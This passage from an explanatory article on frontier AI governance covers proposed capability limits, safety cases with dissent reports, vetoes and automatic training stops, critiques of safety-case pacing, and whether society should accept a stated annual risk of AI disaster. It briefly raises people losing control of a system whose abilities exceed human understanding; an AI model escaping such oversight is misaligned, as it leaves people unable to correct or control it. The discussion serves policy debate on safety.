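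OpenAI's leaders offered one possible definition hours after Amodei's November essay. They proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and said these limits could rise as safety techniques improve. They argued that people might lose control of even a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what people could understand. Their proposal did not settle how to enforce the limits.

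### Should companies have to prove their case first?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Safety-critical industries have long used them, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) takes "safe enough" to mean that a system poses no unacceptable risk, which a safety case can show without proving that failure is impossible.

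In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any company continues a frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. OpenAI described full safety cases as an aspiration. The Chinese journalist 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that under OpenAI's guidelines another team member writes a dissenting report, each senior reviewer can veto the run, and training stops automatically if nobody answers an urgent alarm in time. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said safety cases were among the new requirements slowing its releases.

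Under this approach, the developer has to explain why a model is safe and state the assumptions behind that claim, so critics don't have to show that the model is dangerous. The dissenting report could also help prevent the kind of gradual loosening of standards that preceded the Challenger accident.

According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI's guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. OpenAI also admits that it will be hard to make safety cases for AI as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

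Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the more serious objection that nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve, so a bad safety case might give a dangerous project a stamp of approval. He compares waiting for a model to fail its review to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge, even though the brakes may not work as well as expected. Thieves could also steal the model even if the company never released it.

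### Should society accept a stated risk?

Other hazardous industries accept some risk and try to keep it below a stated limit, such as the American target of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft parts. The best reason to do the same for AI is that avoiding all risk also does harm. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a long delay who could have been saved. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) goes much further, arguing that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction, and that investors frightened off by a pause might not come back. A stated limit would at least let people argue about how much risk is worth taking.

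But passengers choose to fly, while everyone on Earth would bear the risk from a superintelligence. Regulators can also ground an aircraft after a crash and learn from millions of flights. A limit on the risk of irreversible AI disasters would be much harder to enforce. If companies kept to the limit of 0.02% a year, ten years would almost certainly pass without a disaster. If the true risk were 1% a year, 50 times the limit, there would still be a 90% chance of the same result, so regulators might never notice the difference.
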